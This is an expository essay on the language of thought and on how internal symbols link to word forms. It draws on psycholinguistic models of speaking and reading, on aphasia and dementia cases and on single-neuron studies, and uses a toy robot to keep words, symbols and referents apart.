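# How Internal Symbols Are Linked to Words, and Why the Links Do Not Fix Meaning

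## Internal symbols, words and the links between them

Many philosophers and cognitive scientists hold that minds work with internal symbols, which are reusable elements of a thinker's internal representations that combine into larger structures somewhat as words combine into sentences. A thinker with such symbols who also uses a public language, such as English, needs links between the symbols and the words of that language. A link is a stored association between a symbol and a word form, which is the sound, spelling or sign of a word, apart from its meaning. Through the link, the word form can activate the symbol (bring it into use), and the symbol can retrieve the word form. Psychologists study how people store and use these links. Philosophers have mostly asked what makes a symbol stand for cats rather than for dogs or for nothing.

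### The language of thought

The best-known theory of internal symbols is the language of thought hypothesis, which holds that thinking takes place in a mental language that philosophers call mentalese. William of Ockham was the first to develop the idea systematically, around 1323. It faded from discussion in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries, and the American philosopher Jerry Fodor revived it in his book *The Language of Thought* (1975).

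The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis* uses the belief that whales are mammals as an example. Mentalese has a word that denotes whales and a word that denotes mammals, and these can combine in a sentence meaning that whales are mammals. Someone who believes this has the sentence in her "belief box", a placeholder for whatever causal role psychologists find that beliefs have. Desires are in a different box. When she infers that Moby Dick, being a whale, is a mammal, one mental sentence causes the next.

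Crane (1990), in *The Language of Thought*, describes the hypothesis that brains store sentences in electrochemical states, much as computers store them in patterns of electrical impulses, so the brain need not contain tiny letters. He adds that mental sentences need not match English ones word for word. Porot and Mandelbaum (2025), in *The Language of Thought Hypothesis*, liken this mental language, called mentalese, to the machine language of a computer or the formal languages of logic, and contrast it with natural languages such as Spanish and Haitian Creole.

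One of Fodor's reasons for holding that thoughts are strings of symbols with a grammar is that this would help explain reasoning. People who reason from a true thought very often arrive at further true thoughts. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jerry A. Fodor (1935—2017)* quotes Fodor calling this "the most important fact we know about minds". It is puzzling that a physical object can do this, but Alan Turing's work on computation suggested how. A machine can detect that one string has the shape "if P then Q" and another the shape "P", and write down "Q", with no access to what P and Q mean. The output will be true whenever the inputs are. If thoughts are strings of this kind, a brain can do the same.

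Fodor also argued from the range of thoughts people can have. Someone who can think that Mary gave the test tube to John's daughter can also think that she gave it to John's daughter's daughter, and so on, with no obvious end. A finite stock of symbols and rules that can be applied repeatedly would explain this "productivity". Someone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John, as one would expect if both thoughts contain the same symbols arranged differently. Philosophers call this "systematicity".

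The productivity argument is weaker than the systematicity argument, because nobody ever has infinitely many thoughts and a critic can dismiss the limitless capacity as a convenient idealisation. The systematicity argument, which Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn published in 1988, concerns neural networks (webs of simple connected units, with no explicit sentences). As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, an engineer can build a network that represents both the thought that John loves Mary and the thought that Mary loves John, but can just as well build one that represents only the first. So the network framework does not by itself explain why every known mind can represent both. Some critics reply that real minds are less systematic than Fodor and Pylyshyn assumed, and others that networks can have sentence-like structure.

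Fodor thought his best argument for the language of thought hypothesis came from scientific practice. Successful theories of vision and sentence comprehension describe inferences over internal representations, so anyone who accepts the theories should accept the representations. The strength of this argument depends on the current science, and cognitive scientists now also work with mental maps, images and vectors. Porot and Mandelbaum, who favour the hypothesis, say its defenders now treat it as a working hypothesis among competitors, which seems about right, and ask how many languages of thought one person might have.

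An early objection from the philosopher Daniel Dennett helps clarify what the hypothesis covers. A programmer told him that a rival's chess program "thinks it should get its queen out early". This description was useful for predicting the program's play, but no string of symbols in the program meant anything like that. Fodor answered by separating the symbols from the rules for handling them, arguing that a thought needs a mental sentence when it is a step in someone's reasoning, but that the machinery can follow a rule without one.

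### Thinking in English

A simpler, common-sense view is that people think in the language they speak. The philosopher Carruthers reviews the evidence for and against this view in *The cognitive functions of language*. The supporting evidence includes studies using a method devised by the psychologist Russell Hurlburt, in which people wore headphones through the day and noted what was passing through their minds whenever they heard a random bleep. All the normal subjects reported inner speech, in between 7% and 80% of the sampled moments, and most reported it in more than half. Carruthers warns that the samples were small and that some subjects may have reported sentences because they assumed that thoughts come in sentences. Even if the figures are accurate, they show only that inner speech is common, which could also be true if it were a running commentary on thinking. According to Carruthers,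 most cognitive scientists believe that language carries thoughts into and out of the mind, while the thinking takes place in some other medium.

In *Natural language and thought*, Hauser defends the common-sense view that our languages of thought are public languages. He appeals to inner experience, to the fact that clearly unbounded thinking is found in creatures whose language has unbounded sentences, and to economy, since investigators should look first to the languages they know exist. The second argument is now a little weaker. Porot and Mandelbaum cite evidence, which they call controversial, that some animals build up representations without limit and without words. It comes from work on how scrub jays hide food and how baboons keep track of rank in their troop.

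Rosemary Varley studied a man with severe aphasia (loss of language through brain damage) whose case is more damaging to Hauser's view. He could neither produce nor understand sentences, and his remaining vocabulary was almost entirely nouns. He still drove, managed the family finances and passed tests that required him to work out what another person falsely believed. He had learned a language before he lost it, so his case leaves open how much language contributes to a developing mind. It does show that an adult can reason about quite complicated matters without a working grammar of English.

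English sentences can also be ambiguous in a way that thoughts seem not to be. "Flying planes can be dangerous" has two grammatical structures, so it can mean either that piloting planes can be dangerous or that planes overhead can be. Crane assumes that no thought is ambiguous. Anyone who thinks in English must therefore think in something richer than the bare string of words. Carruthers thinks language has a real but limited role in combining information from different mental faculties. He assigns that role to what the linguist Noam Chomsky calls Logical Form, a level at which a sentence's structure is explicit.

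Limited claims of this sort have fared better than Hauser's. In *Talking to Ourselves*, Munroe argues that people cannot think about whole numbers as such without number words or a similar code, and that this thinking consists of using the code silently. He does not extend the claim to all thought.

The dispute matters less for meaning than one might expect. Even if Hauser is right that the inner counterpart of the spoken word "cat" is also an English word, it is still an item in someone's head, and one can still ask what makes it about cats.

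### An agent with three symbols

Everyday talk about "the word *cat*" mixes up a word form, an internal symbol, and whatever the symbol is about. A toy example can separate them. A simple household robot has three internal symbols, G17, G18 and G19, and works in a house with a cat called Tib and a doormat that the family calls Mat. The labels are deliberately arbitrary because if the designer had written CAT instead of G17, anyone inspecting the program would supply the meaning without noticing.

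The robot stores one thought, G19(G17, G18). G19 is a relation symbol with two slots, and the order of the slots matters. The robot also has a table of links:

| Internal symbol | Spelling | Sound |
|---|---|---|
| G17 | "Tib" | /tɪb/ |
| G18 | "Mat" | /mæt/ |
| G19 | "on" | /ɒn/ |

Finally, it has one grammar rule, which pairs the pattern "X is on Y" with G19(X, Y). The word "is" has no row of its own because it is part of this pattern.

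The word "Tib" is three letters long, the symbol G17 is a state of the robot's memory, and Tib is a cat with fur. If the family renames the cat Moll, the word form changes but the symbol and the animal do not. If the designer moves everything in the robot's memory to new addresses, only the symbol's physical form changes. If Tib runs away for good, the word and the symbol remain.

With this equipment the robot can use language in four ways.

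- **Reading.** The camera picks up the letters "Tib is on Mat". The robot finds "Tib", "on" and "Mat" in the spelling column, which activates G17, G19 and G18, and the grammar rule puts the first name in the first slot. The result is G19(G17, G18). From "Mat is on Tib" the same three rows give G19(G18, G17), which is a different thought.
- **Listening.** The microphone picks up sounds, and the robot searches the sound column. From there on everything goes as in reading, and the same thought comes out.
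- **Speaking.** The robot starts from the stored thought. The rule supplies the pattern "X is on Y", the sound column supplies the words for the two slots, and the loudspeaker does the rest.
- **Writing.** This is speaking with the spelling column and a printer.

All four routes pass through the same symbols, so the robot can combine routes to do other things. For instance, it can take dictation without a direct link between sounds and spellings, by going from /tɪb/ to G17 and then from G17 to "Tib". The table and the rule are part of the robot's machinery, like the rules in Dennett's chess program, and the robot does not have thoughts about them.

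This robot learns a new word by adding a row, and Fodor's account of how children learn words is close to that. In his view, a child who learns "cat" tests the hypothesis that "cat" denotes cats, and to frame that hypothesis she must already have a mentalese symbol that denotes cats. Fodor concluded that nobody learns mentalese, by which he meant that people acquire concepts through experience but not by testing hypotheses. Critics found it close to preposterous that a child could be born equipped to think about carburetors. Others, including the psychologist Susan Carey, reply that hypothesis-testing is only one way to learn a concept, and the dispute continues. On either view, a word form cannot be linked until there is a symbol to link it to.

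### Why a word seems to contain its meaning

People who hear "butterfly" simply expect a butterfly, with no sense of looking the word up in a table. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Feel the Meaning*, an essay on how words mislead their users, explains this by the need for speed. If someone shouts "Tiger!", a listener who first reflects that her fellow tribe members associate these syllables with their own concept of a tiger will be too slow to escape. So one would expect as few steps as possible between recognising the syllables and activating the concept. He pictures the mind as a small network in which one central unit stands for a category, such as "blegg", an invented word for certain blue egg-shaped objects. The unit that recognises the sound "blegg" connects directly to this central unit. He suggests that the label and the concept then feel like nearly the same thing from the inside, and the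 meaning feels like a property of the word, as redness seems to be a property of an apple.

Yudkowsky illustrates this with an argument over whether a falling tree makes a sound when nobody hears it. Albert insists that "sound" means vibrations in the air, while Barry insists that it means an experience of hearing. Each feels that he is reporting a fact about the word. According to Yudkowsky, the word retrieves a different concept in each man's brain, as it would in two robots whose tables pair the same spelling with different symbols.

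The essay reports no experiments, and its argument from speed is weaker than it looks, since a process can be very fast and still have several stages. Even so, it explains convincingly why the distinction between word and symbol is so easy to miss. But it does not separate the symbol from what the symbol is about. Yudkowsky explains what joins the syllables to the tiger concept and takes for granted that the concept is about tigers.

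### Reference, truth conditions and borrowed meaning

Philosophers use a few terms to discuss meaning. *Reference* is the relation between a word or symbol and the thing or kind it stands for. The name "London", for example, refers to a city on the Thames. *Truth conditions* are how the world must be for a sentence or thought to be true. John's belief that Paris is north of London is true if and only if Paris is north of London. The belief is false, because Paris is south of London, but it still has that truth condition. *Content*, or meaning, is the general term for what a symbol or thought represents.

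The truth conditions of a mental sentence depend on what its symbols refer to. If G17 refers to Tib, G18 to the doormat and G19 to the relation of being on top of, then G19(G17, G18) is true while Tib is on the doormat and false once she goes upstairs. This example assumes what the symbols refer to. The rules of mentalese can explain how a mental sentence gets its meaning from its parts but, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they leave open how the simplest parts get theirs.

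How public words get their meaning is fairly clear. "Milk" on a shopping list is about milk because the person who wrote it meant to buy milk, and because English speakers share a convention about the word. This meaning is *derived*, because the word gets it from something else that already has meaning. The shopper's intention, however, seems to be about milk in its own right, without anyone interpreting it. Meaning of that kind is called *original*.

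Crane shows why internal symbols cannot all get their meaning the way the shopping list does. People use words intentionally, but nobody uses the symbols in their own brain intentionally. If such use gave the symbols their meaning, a little person inside the head would have to use them, and that person would need symbols too, and so on forever. Fodor stopped the regress by denying that anyone has to understand mentalese. Its symbols function in thinking without an interpreter. That reply seems right, but it doesn't explain where the symbols' meaning comes from. Fodor admitted in 1985 that there was "no adequate account" of how mental representations have meaning, and he later looked for one in causal contact with the world.

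The robot's designer may have intended G17 to stand for Tib, and if so, G17 has at least a borrowed meaning. Nobody assigned meanings to the symbols in a human brain in this way. Two questions therefore remain for people, and for the robot if we set aside its designer's intentions. What do the links between symbols and words do, and what makes a symbol such as G17 about a cat?

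## How people get from concept to word and from word to concept

The household robot went from symbol to word form in one step, by looking it up in a table. People take several steps, which psychologists have worked out mainly from reaction times, slips of the tongue and the effects of brain damage. Most of these researchers write about concepts rather than internal symbols, but their findings hold whether or not a concept is a word of mentalese.

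### Speaking

People in conversation produce two or three words a second. *A theory of lexical access in speech production* (Levelt, Roelofs and Meyer, 1999) gives the most influential account of how they do it. Suppose someone has to name a picture of a cat. She first settles on a concept, since the same picture could prompt "cat", "animal" or, if she knows the cat, "Tib". Her choice depends partly on what her listener already knows. The chosen concept then activates a *lemma*, an entry in memory that holds a word's grammatical properties but not its sounds. The lemma for "cat" marks it as a noun with a plural, and the one for the French *chat* also marks it as masculine. Lemmas for related words, such as "dog", become active at the same time and compete with the lemma for "cat", so the speaker occasionally says "dog" instead.

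The speaker retrieves the sounds /k/, /æ/ and /t/ only after selecting the lemma. She then groups them into syllables, rather than retrieving the word already divided, because the divisions shift with the surrounding sounds. For example, the "t" ends the second syllable of "escort" but begins the third syllable of "escorting". Finally, she turns the syllables into instructions for the muscles of speech, perhaps retrieving ready-made instructions for common syllables.

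Peter Indefrey and Levelt later estimated how long each stage takes in picture naming, using reaction times, computer models and recordings of the brain's electrical activity.

| Stage | Estimated duration |
|---|---|
| Settling on the concept | 175 ms |
| Retrieving the lemma | 75 ms |
| Retrieving the sounds | 80 ms |
| Forming syllables | 125 ms |
| Preparing the movements of speech | 145 ms |

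The stages add up to 600 milliseconds. The figure for syllables is based on 25 milliseconds per speech sound, so it would be lower for "cat". Indefrey and Levelt warned against reading the numbers too rigidly, partly because their total came from studies in which people named the same pictures repeatedly. In later experiments, naming times ranged from 470 milliseconds to more than two seconds. *Tracking the time course of multi-word noun phrase production with ERPs* reports that Indefrey's updated estimate put lemma retrieval between about 200 and 290 milliseconds after the picture appears. *Riding the Lexical Speedway*, a critical review, concludes that the data behind the original estimates cannot give a reliable time frame for selecting a word, but it finds good evidence that the search for a word begins within 200 milliseconds.

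There is better evidence for the order of the stages than for their lengths. In 1990 Herbert Schriefers, Antje Meyer and Levelt had people name pictures while hearing other words they were supposed to ignore. A word related in meaning to the picture's name, as "dog" is to "cat", slowed naming only if it began shortly before the picture appeared. A similar-sounding word, such as "cap", sped naming up only if it began with the picture or shortly afterwards. This timing is consistent with speakers choosing among meanings first and retrieving sounds later.

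Gary Dell's rival model also has two steps, but its connections carry activation in both directions. *Unification of behavioural, computational and neural accounts of word production errors* describes its three layers of units, which stand for features of meaning (such as being a pet), words and speech sounds. Seeing a cat activates its features, and these activate "cat" and, more weakly, "dog" and "rat". The words activate their sounds, and the sounds pass activation back to every word that contains them. "Rat" therefore gets support twice, from the features it shares with "cat" and from the shared sounds. This would explain why speakers say "rat" for "cat" more often than they would if errors of meaning and errors of sound arose separately. Levelt and his colleagues think instead that speakers check their inner speech before saying it aloud, and that "rat" tends to get past the check because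 it is so much like "cat".

Dell's model has been especially useful for studying aphasia. According to *Maintenance Versus Transmission Deficits*, it can produce five kinds of error. For "cat" these might be "dog" (related in meaning), "mat" (related in sound), "rat" (both), "pen" (neither) and "cag" (not a word). Weakening the connections between meanings and words produces mostly wrong words, while weakening those between words and sounds produces mostly non-words. So a patient's errors give some indication of which connections are damaged.

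Other evidence favours a less strict sequence than Levelt's. *Phonological similarity affects production of gestures* reports that people produced gestures differently when the gestures' labels sounded alike, even though nobody spoke. *Early Parallel Activation of Semantics and Phonology in Picture Naming*, a study of the magnetic fields that brain activity produces, reports that meaning and sound become active together early on. I expect models with strictly separate stages to be replaced, but this matters little for how concepts are linked to words. Both kinds of model treat concepts, words and sounds as distinct, and in both, getting from one to another takes more than looking up a single row in a table.

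People can get to a word from a definition as well as from a picture. *Referential and inferential production across the lifespan* describes an experiment in which people did both, with written definitions such as "Animal from which we obtain honey". People arrive at "bee" differently in the two tasks, but once they have chosen the word, they retrieve its sounds in much the same way.

### Listening

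A listener starts to get from sounds to a concept before the word is over. In a Dutch experiment, Pienie Zwitserlood played people the beginning of a word that could be either *kapitein* (captain) or *kapitaal* (capital). At that point, they were quicker to recognise both written words related to ships and written words related to money.

Experiments of this kind rely on *priming*, in which one word speeds up the response to a related one. David Meyer and Roger Schvaneveldt showed the effect in 1971 by asking people whether two strings of letters were both real words. People answered about 85 milliseconds faster for related pairs, such as "bread" and "butter", than for unrelated pairs, such as "bread" and "doctor". Researchers can therefore use priming to find out which concepts a word has activated, including ones the listener never notices.

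David Swinney studied ambiguous words in 1979. His participants listened to a passage about a man who found "several spiders, roaches, and other bugs" in the corner of his room. Just as they heard "bugs", a string of letters appeared on a screen, and they had to decide whether it was a word. They were faster for "ant" than for unrelated words. They were also faster for "spy", which relates to "bugs" in the sense of hidden microphones, even though the passage was about insects. When the string appeared a few syllables later, they were faster only for "ant".

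In 1981 William Onifer and Swinney tested words with one common and one rarer sense. According to the teaching page *Cross modal lexical decision*, both senses primed related words at first, whichever sense the sentence favoured. After 1.5 seconds, only the sense that fitted the sentence still primed them. So even a rare sense becomes active briefly when the sentence rules it out.

Swinney now seems to have gone too far in concluding from his results that listeners retrieve every sense of a word automatically and consult the context afterwards. *Words in context*, which reports recordings of electrical brain activity, finds that context can weaken the effect of an association between words. It also finds that the effects of single words and of whole sentences have a similar time course, which suggests that people partly combine retrieving a word with fitting it into the sentence.

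Ambiguous words also show that activating a concept is not enough to make it part of what a listener understands. When someone hears "bugs" in a sentence about insects, the word activates her concept of listening devices for a fraction of a second. She still understands the sentence correctly, and she has no thought about espionage.

### Reading and writing

A reader could get from spelling to meaning in two ways. She could recognise the letters of "cat" and activate the concept directly, as the robot does. Or she could turn the letters into sounds and then recognise the spoken word. The second route lets people read an unfamiliar name or a nonsense word such as "blint", but they can't use it to distinguish "sun" from "son" because the two words sound the same.

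Skilled readers seem to use both sound and spelling to get from a printed word to its concept. In 1987 Guy Van Orden asked people whether printed words belonged to a category. They mistakenly said that "rows" was a flower far more often than they did for a word such as "robs", which looks about as much like "rose" but sounds different. The sound of "rows" had evidently activated the concept of a flower. On most trials, though, they answered correctly, so spelling must also have contributed.

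John Marshall and Freda Newcombe described patients with brain damage who depended heavily on one route. One man read "listen" as "Liston" and explained that this was the boxer (Sonny Liston, a heavyweight champion). He had sounded out the letters, including the silent "t", and understood the word he heard himself say. Another man read "canary" as "parrot". The two words sound nothing alike, so his error is hard to explain if he reached the meaning through sound. He had apparently gone from the spelling to roughly the right concept and then chosen the wrong word for it.

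Researchers still disagree about how people get from a written word to its sound and meaning. Max Coltheart and others favour a stored list of whole words and a set of rules that convert letters to sounds. Others, including Mark Seidenberg and James McClelland, favour networks that learn all the connections from examples. These networks also have one path directly from spelling to meaning and another through sound, so the disagreement is mostly about whether people need stored entries and explicit rules.

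People do not always need to retrieve a word's sound before they can write it. In 1997, Brenda Rapp, Lisa Benzing and Alfonso Caramazza described a stroke patient, P.W., who could often write the name of a picture when he could not say it. He did not have a problem with moving his mouth, because he often said a different word with a related meaning. He also understood the words, so he had not lost the concepts. For these words, at least, he must have gone from meaning to spelling without first retrieving the correct sounds.

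In 1991, Caramazza and Argye Hillis described two patients who had trouble with verbs, one only when speaking and the other only when writing. Both did much better with nouns, even when the noun and verb had the same form, like "crack" in "a crack in the mirror" and "don't crack the nuts". A general loss of the concept would have affected both speech and writing, so this looks like damage to particular links between words and their sounds or spellings. Single cases like these show that writing can bypass sound, but not how often it does in healthy writers.

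Other paths avoid concepts. *Treatment of the Linguistic and Temporal Components of Lexical Activation* distinguishes naming a picture, which begins with a concept, from repeating a word, which can go straight from the sounds heard to the sounds spoken. People can repeat "blint" without knowing what it means. The robot could not do this, because every path in its design passed through a symbol.

### Losing the word and losing the concept

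When a word is on the tip of the tongue, people are sure they know it but cannot produce it. Roger Brown and David McNeill induced this state in 1966 by reading 56 students the definitions of 49 uncommon words, such as "sextant". Students in this state guessed the word's first letter correctly more than half the time and often knew how many syllables it had. *The Tip-of-the-Tongue Phenomenon*, a recent review, reports that hearing the first sound or syllable often brings back the rest of the word. In these cases, both the concept and part of the word form are active.

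Italian nouns are masculine or feminine, and the gender often has nothing to do with meaning. In 1997, Gabriella Vigliocco and colleagues found that Italians with a noun on the tip of the tongue could usually name its gender. This fits Levelt's model, in which the speaker has retrieved the lemma but not the sounds. Caramazza and Michele Miozzo replied that speakers sometimes know a sound of the missing word but not its gender, which should not happen if the lemma always comes first. Both findings show that people can retrieve part of a word without the rest.

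*Anomia*, a difficulty finding words that is common in aphasia, is a lasting and more severe version of the same trouble. Someone with anomia may be unable to name a comb but can explain what it is for, mime using it and point to it when someone else says "comb". *Lexical retrieval in fluent and nonfluent aphasia* describes the prevailing view that, in aphasia after a stroke, the words are still in memory but the patient has trouble retrieving them. Consistent with this, many patients find a word on one occasion but not the next.

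In *semantic dementia*, the concepts themselves deteriorate. Elizabeth Warrington described three such patients in 1975. The disease mainly damages the front of the temporal lobes, which lie behind the temples. Patients still speak fluently and grammatically, but with fewer and vaguer words. They may call a zebra a horse, later an animal, and eventually a thing. Giving them the first sound of the right word does not help much.

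Tests that use no words confirm that the problem goes beyond vocabulary. In one, patients see a picture of a pyramid and have to decide whether it goes with a palm tree or a pine. People with semantic dementia do worse on such tests as the disease progresses. Sasha Bozeat and colleagues showed patients a drawing of an animal and asked them to reproduce it after a short delay. Some drew a duck with four legs, so they had lost basic knowledge about ducks as well as the word for them.

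A person can still know a word's form after losing most of the concept. Myrna Schwartz and colleagues studied a woman with progressive dementia who could read aloud words she no longer understood. She once read "hyena" correctly and then asked what on earth that was. Her difficulty is nearly the opposite of that of the person with anomia, who knows what a comb is but cannot say the word.

The two conditions overlap. People with semantic dementia also have great difficulty naming things, as expected if naming begins with the concept, and some people with aphasia have mild trouble with concepts. But the conditions differ in which tests patients fail, how much prompts help them and, usually, which part of the brain is affected. This is strong evidence that a word and its concept are not a single item in memory, even though they feel like one. The differences don't show how closely one person's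 concept of a comb resembles another's.

### Reasoning with severe aphasia

Some people with aphasia can still use their concepts to reason. The man whom Rosemary Varley studied could reason about other people's false beliefs, and in 2005 Varley and colleagues found that three men with large injuries to the left side of the brain could still do arithmetic. None of the three could reliably work out who did what to whom in a sentence such as "The man killed the lion". Yet they knew that 59 − 13 and 13 − 59 have different answers, and they could solve problems with brackets. They had kept something that looks rather like a grammar for numbers, despite losing their grammar for sentences.

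Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson (2024) review many such results in *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought*. They report that some people with severe aphasia can think through plans, reason logically and causally, understand what others believe, find their way around and judge which objects go together. They also cite brain scans of healthy people, in which a set of areas, mostly in the left frontal and temporal lobes, responds when people listen, read, speak or write. These areas are largely inactive while people do arithmetic, solve logic problems, read computer code or think about what someone else believes, and other areas are active instead. There are also people with fairly intact language and impaired reasoning.

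Fedorenko and colleagues conclude that no form of thought tested so far requires language, though they acknowledge that a future task might turn out to need the language areas. Their evidence also comes from patients who reason well despite impaired language. In a group of stroke patients studied by Juliana Baldo and colleagues, those with worse language tended to do worse on a problem-solving test in which they had to discover the rule for sorting a set of cards. Fedorenko and colleagues reply that language areas lie close to areas for reasoning, so one injury will often damage both. This seems right, and a single patient who reasons well without sentences is enough to show that it can be done, whatever the average across patients. But the correlation might still mean that words make some reasoning easier.

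These adults had learned to talk before they fell ill, so evidence about how language contributes to a developing mind has to come from people who grew up with little language. Some deaf children with hearing parents spend years with almost no access to speech or sign. Fedorenko and colleagues report that these children can still learn mathematics, reason about relations and follow chains of causes. However, some of their reasoning develops late, and lack of language harms many aspects of their cognition. So language probably contributes quite a lot to a developing mind, at least by supplying information about the world, even if reasoning does not depend on it.

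One could also deny that these patients have lost language in the relevant sense. The linguist Watumull argues in *Language Is a “Quite Useless” Tool*, a reply to Fedorenko and colleagues, that language creates thoughts instead of expressing them, and that people use it primarily to communicate with themselves. Someone who agrees could say that aphasia destroys access to words and sentences but leaves this deeper system intact. Carruthers could say something similar about Logical Form. I find this position hard to refute, but it gives up most of what made the common-sense view attractive. A system that still works when a person cannot understand "The man killed the lion" is not English in any ordinary sense, and it is hard to see how it would differ from mentalese.

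None of this shows that mentalese exists. Fedorenko and colleagues list it as an open question whether thinking uses symbols, the graded patterns of neural networks, or both.

### Neurons that respond to a face and a name

Surgeons sometimes place fine electrodes in the brains of people with severe epilepsy to find where the seizures begin. With the patients' consent, researchers can also record from single neurons. In *Explicit Encoding of Multimodal Percepts by Single Neurons in the Human Brain* (2009), Rodrigo Quian Quiroga and colleagues used such recordings to study the medial temporal lobe, a region deep in the brain that is important for memory. When they found a neuron that responded to a particular person or object, they presented the written name, the spoken name and three different pictures of that person or object.

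Some neurons responded to a person's picture, written name and spoken name. *An extension of the localist representation theory* cites a neuron in the left hippocampus that fired in response to three pictures of the television host Oprah Winfrey and to her written and spoken name. A neuron in another part of the medial temporal lobe responded to pictures of Saddam Hussein and to his written and spoken name, but to nothing else in the test. Quian Quiroga and colleagues also found that responses depended less on the form of presentation at later stages of processing in this region, and that a new response of this kind can develop within a day or two.

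These neurons behave as internal symbols linked to words should, since a face, a printed name and a spoken name all activate them. But a single neuron is probably not the symbol for one concept, as G17 is in the robot. The neuron that responded to Oprah Winfrey also responded, more weakly, to the actress Whoopi Goldberg. Researchers can show a patient only a limited number of pictures, so a neuron that responds to one person in the test might also respond to others who were not included. Stephen Waydo and colleagues estimated in 2006 that such a neuron probably responds to dozens of different things. If so, a concept would correspond to a large group of neurons, each of which also takes part in other groups.

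Rey, De Falco and colleagues (2018), in *Encoding of long-term associations through neural unitization*, found neurons that each responded to several things, usually ones the patient associated with one another. Such a neuron might help someone remember that two people are connected. Rey, Gori and colleagues (2020), in *Single Neuron Coding of Identity in the Human Hippocampal Formation*, suggest that neurons in the hippocampal formation mostly do not encode details of how things look or sound, and that a full memory also needs other brain areas to supply those details.

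Neurons can respond to smells in much the same way. *Single-neuron representations of odours in the human brain* (2024) describes a neuron that responded to a picture of a banana, the smell of banana and the written word "banana". Another neuron responded to the picture, smell and name of liquorice, and also to the smell of anise, which liquorice sweets often contain. *Characterization of the spatiotemporal representations of visual, semantic, and memorability features* (2026) reported recordings from 1,770 neurons in 15 patients, and the activity of some neurons varied with the kind of object in a picture. That study was much larger than most, but it used pictures rather than words, so it provides little evidence about how concepts are linked to words.

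The most detailed evidence on the meanings of words in ordinary sentences comes from *Semantic encoding during language comprehension at single-cell resolution* (Jamali, Grannan and colleagues, 2024). The researchers recorded from 287 neurons in the left prefrontal cortex of 13 people who were awake during brain surgery. Each participant heard about 130 sentences on average. The researchers sorted the words into nine groups, such as animals, foods and actions, and found that 48 of the neurons responded selectively to particular groups. A computer could use the activity of these neurons to pick the right group for a new word 36% of the time, compared with 11% by guessing.

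The neurons responded to more than sound. Their activity differed more between "sun" and "son", which sound the same, than between words such as "son" and "dad", which sound different but belong to the same group. Context also had a large effect. The neurons were less selective when participants heard the words in a random order. In sentences, the computer picked the right group for 26% of the most predictable words but only 10% of the least predictable ones, which is no better than guessing. The neurons' activity may therefore have partly reflected an expectation of what was coming rather than the meaning of the word just heard. Jamali and colleagues did not test whether the neurons also respond when people see pictures or say the words themselves.

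*Single-neuronal elements of speech production in humans* describes prefrontal neurons whose activity reflects a planned word's sounds, their order and their division into syllables before the person says it. This is roughly the neural activity we would expect from the later stages of Levelt's model, but it does not distinguish his model from Dell's.

These results make it much easier to believe that a face, a smell, a sound and a string of letters can all activate the same thing in someone's head. It is less clear that they help explain why that thing has the meaning it does. Jamali and colleagues grouped words by their use in a large collection of English texts, where "rain" and "clouds" tend to appear among similar words. From a neuron whose activity follows these groups, we can learn which words the brain treats alike, even if we have no idea how "rain" or "clouds" came to be about the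 weather.

The same goes for the Oprah Winfrey neuron. The researchers could give it that name because they already knew who was in the photographs and whose name they were playing. Its firing would fit equally well with a neuron that stands for Winfrey, for talk-show hosts, or for something the patient associates with both Winfrey and Goldberg. We could rule out some of these by using more pictures to learn what else activates the neuron, but we would still need a reason to think that it stands for what activates it.

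## How well words match the concepts they call up

The household robot's table pairs each word with exactly one symbol and each symbol with exactly one word. People's words and concepts do not match so neatly. "Bank" calls up two unrelated concepts, "snake" and "serpent" call up the same one, and "it" does not seem to call up any. These might be minor exceptions, or the match might be poor throughout.

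In *Words as Mental Paintbrush Handles*, Yudkowsky describes the word "apple" as a tag on a wordless concept. The concept lets a person recognise an apple, picture one, remember its taste or imagine a "cheese apple". Five letters could not hold all that. The brain uses them to find the concept, much as a computer program uses the address stored in a pointer to find data. When Yudkowsky thought of the phrase "triangular lightbulb", he pictured a pyramid with sharp edges, and the edges became smooth before he had thought anything in words. He had never seen such a bulb, so he was not remembering one. His evidence is introspection, but it is hard to disagree that a concept contains far more than its label. It is less clear how many concepts have a tag, or whether the same tag always leads to the same concept.

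### Fewer concepts than words, as many, or more

Sperber and Wilson (1998), in *The Mapping between the Mental and the Public Lexicon*, compare three views of how many concepts there are relative to words. They use "concept" to mean a lasting, elementary structure in the mind, like a file in which someone keeps what she knows about a thing. There could be fewer concepts than words, if many words abbreviate definitions built from a small stock of basic concepts. There could be roughly one concept for each word, which was Fodor's view. Sperber and Wilson believe there are far more concepts than words.

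If words abbreviate definitions, "bachelor" calls up the complex concept of an unmarried man, and "kill" that of causing to die. Fodor objected that most words have no plausible definition. He also pointed out that people understand "kill" as easily as "die", although "kill" ought to take longer if they have to unpack a definition that contains dying. The argument from speed is weaker, because a listener might store a definition and unpack it only when she needs it. The lack of definitions is a more serious problem, since philosophers have produced very few that everyone accepts, despite centuries of trying. Fodor concluded that the symbols of thought are probably "rather directly represented in the resources we use for communication".

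Sperber and Wilson accept Fodor's case against definitions but not his conclusion that there are about as many concepts as words. If there are not fewer concepts than words, there could also be many more, a possibility Fodor did not consider. They suggest that most English speakers have a concept of an uncle-or-aunt, with plenty of beliefs about how such relatives behave, although English has no single word for it. People also recognise a friend's mood, a kind of weather or a particular pain, and know what to expect from it, without having a word for it.

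They do not count every difference that people can perceive as a separate concept. By one estimate people can tell millions of colours apart, while English has a few hundred colour terms, but someone can see that two reds differ without storing a concept of each. Their more general argument is that new concepts arise more easily than new words. They guess that fewer than a dozen new words a year became established in most speech communities of the past, since a new word needs many people to coordinate. Forming a new concept takes only a change in one person's memory, which might happen a few times a day. At three a day, that would be more than a thousand a year.

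Nobody has measured either rate. A sceptic could say that someone who recognises her friend's mood is combining concepts she already has, such as tiredness and resentment, rather than forming a new one. Sperber and Wilson agree that psychologists would have to settle how often people form new concepts. People seem very likely to have some concepts without words, but the claim that most concepts lack words remains a conjecture.

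### Code and inference

Fodor's view fits well with the *code model* of communication, in which a speaker turns her thought into a sentence with the same content and the listener turns the sentence back into the thought. Our robot communicates this way. It converts G19(G17, G18) into "Tib is on Mat", and a second robot with the same table could recover the same thought. If people always did this, they would need a word or phrase for every concept they wanted to convey.

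Sperber and Wilson defend an *inferential model*, which they developed from the work of the philosopher Paul Grice. In their view, a speaker only has to give her listener good evidence of what she means, and the evidence need not be verbal. When Peter asks Mary whether she wants to go to the cinema, she can half-close her eyes and pretend to yawn, and he will gather that she is tired and does not want to go. If she says "I'm tired" instead, her words give him similar evidence, and he still has to infer that she is refusing.

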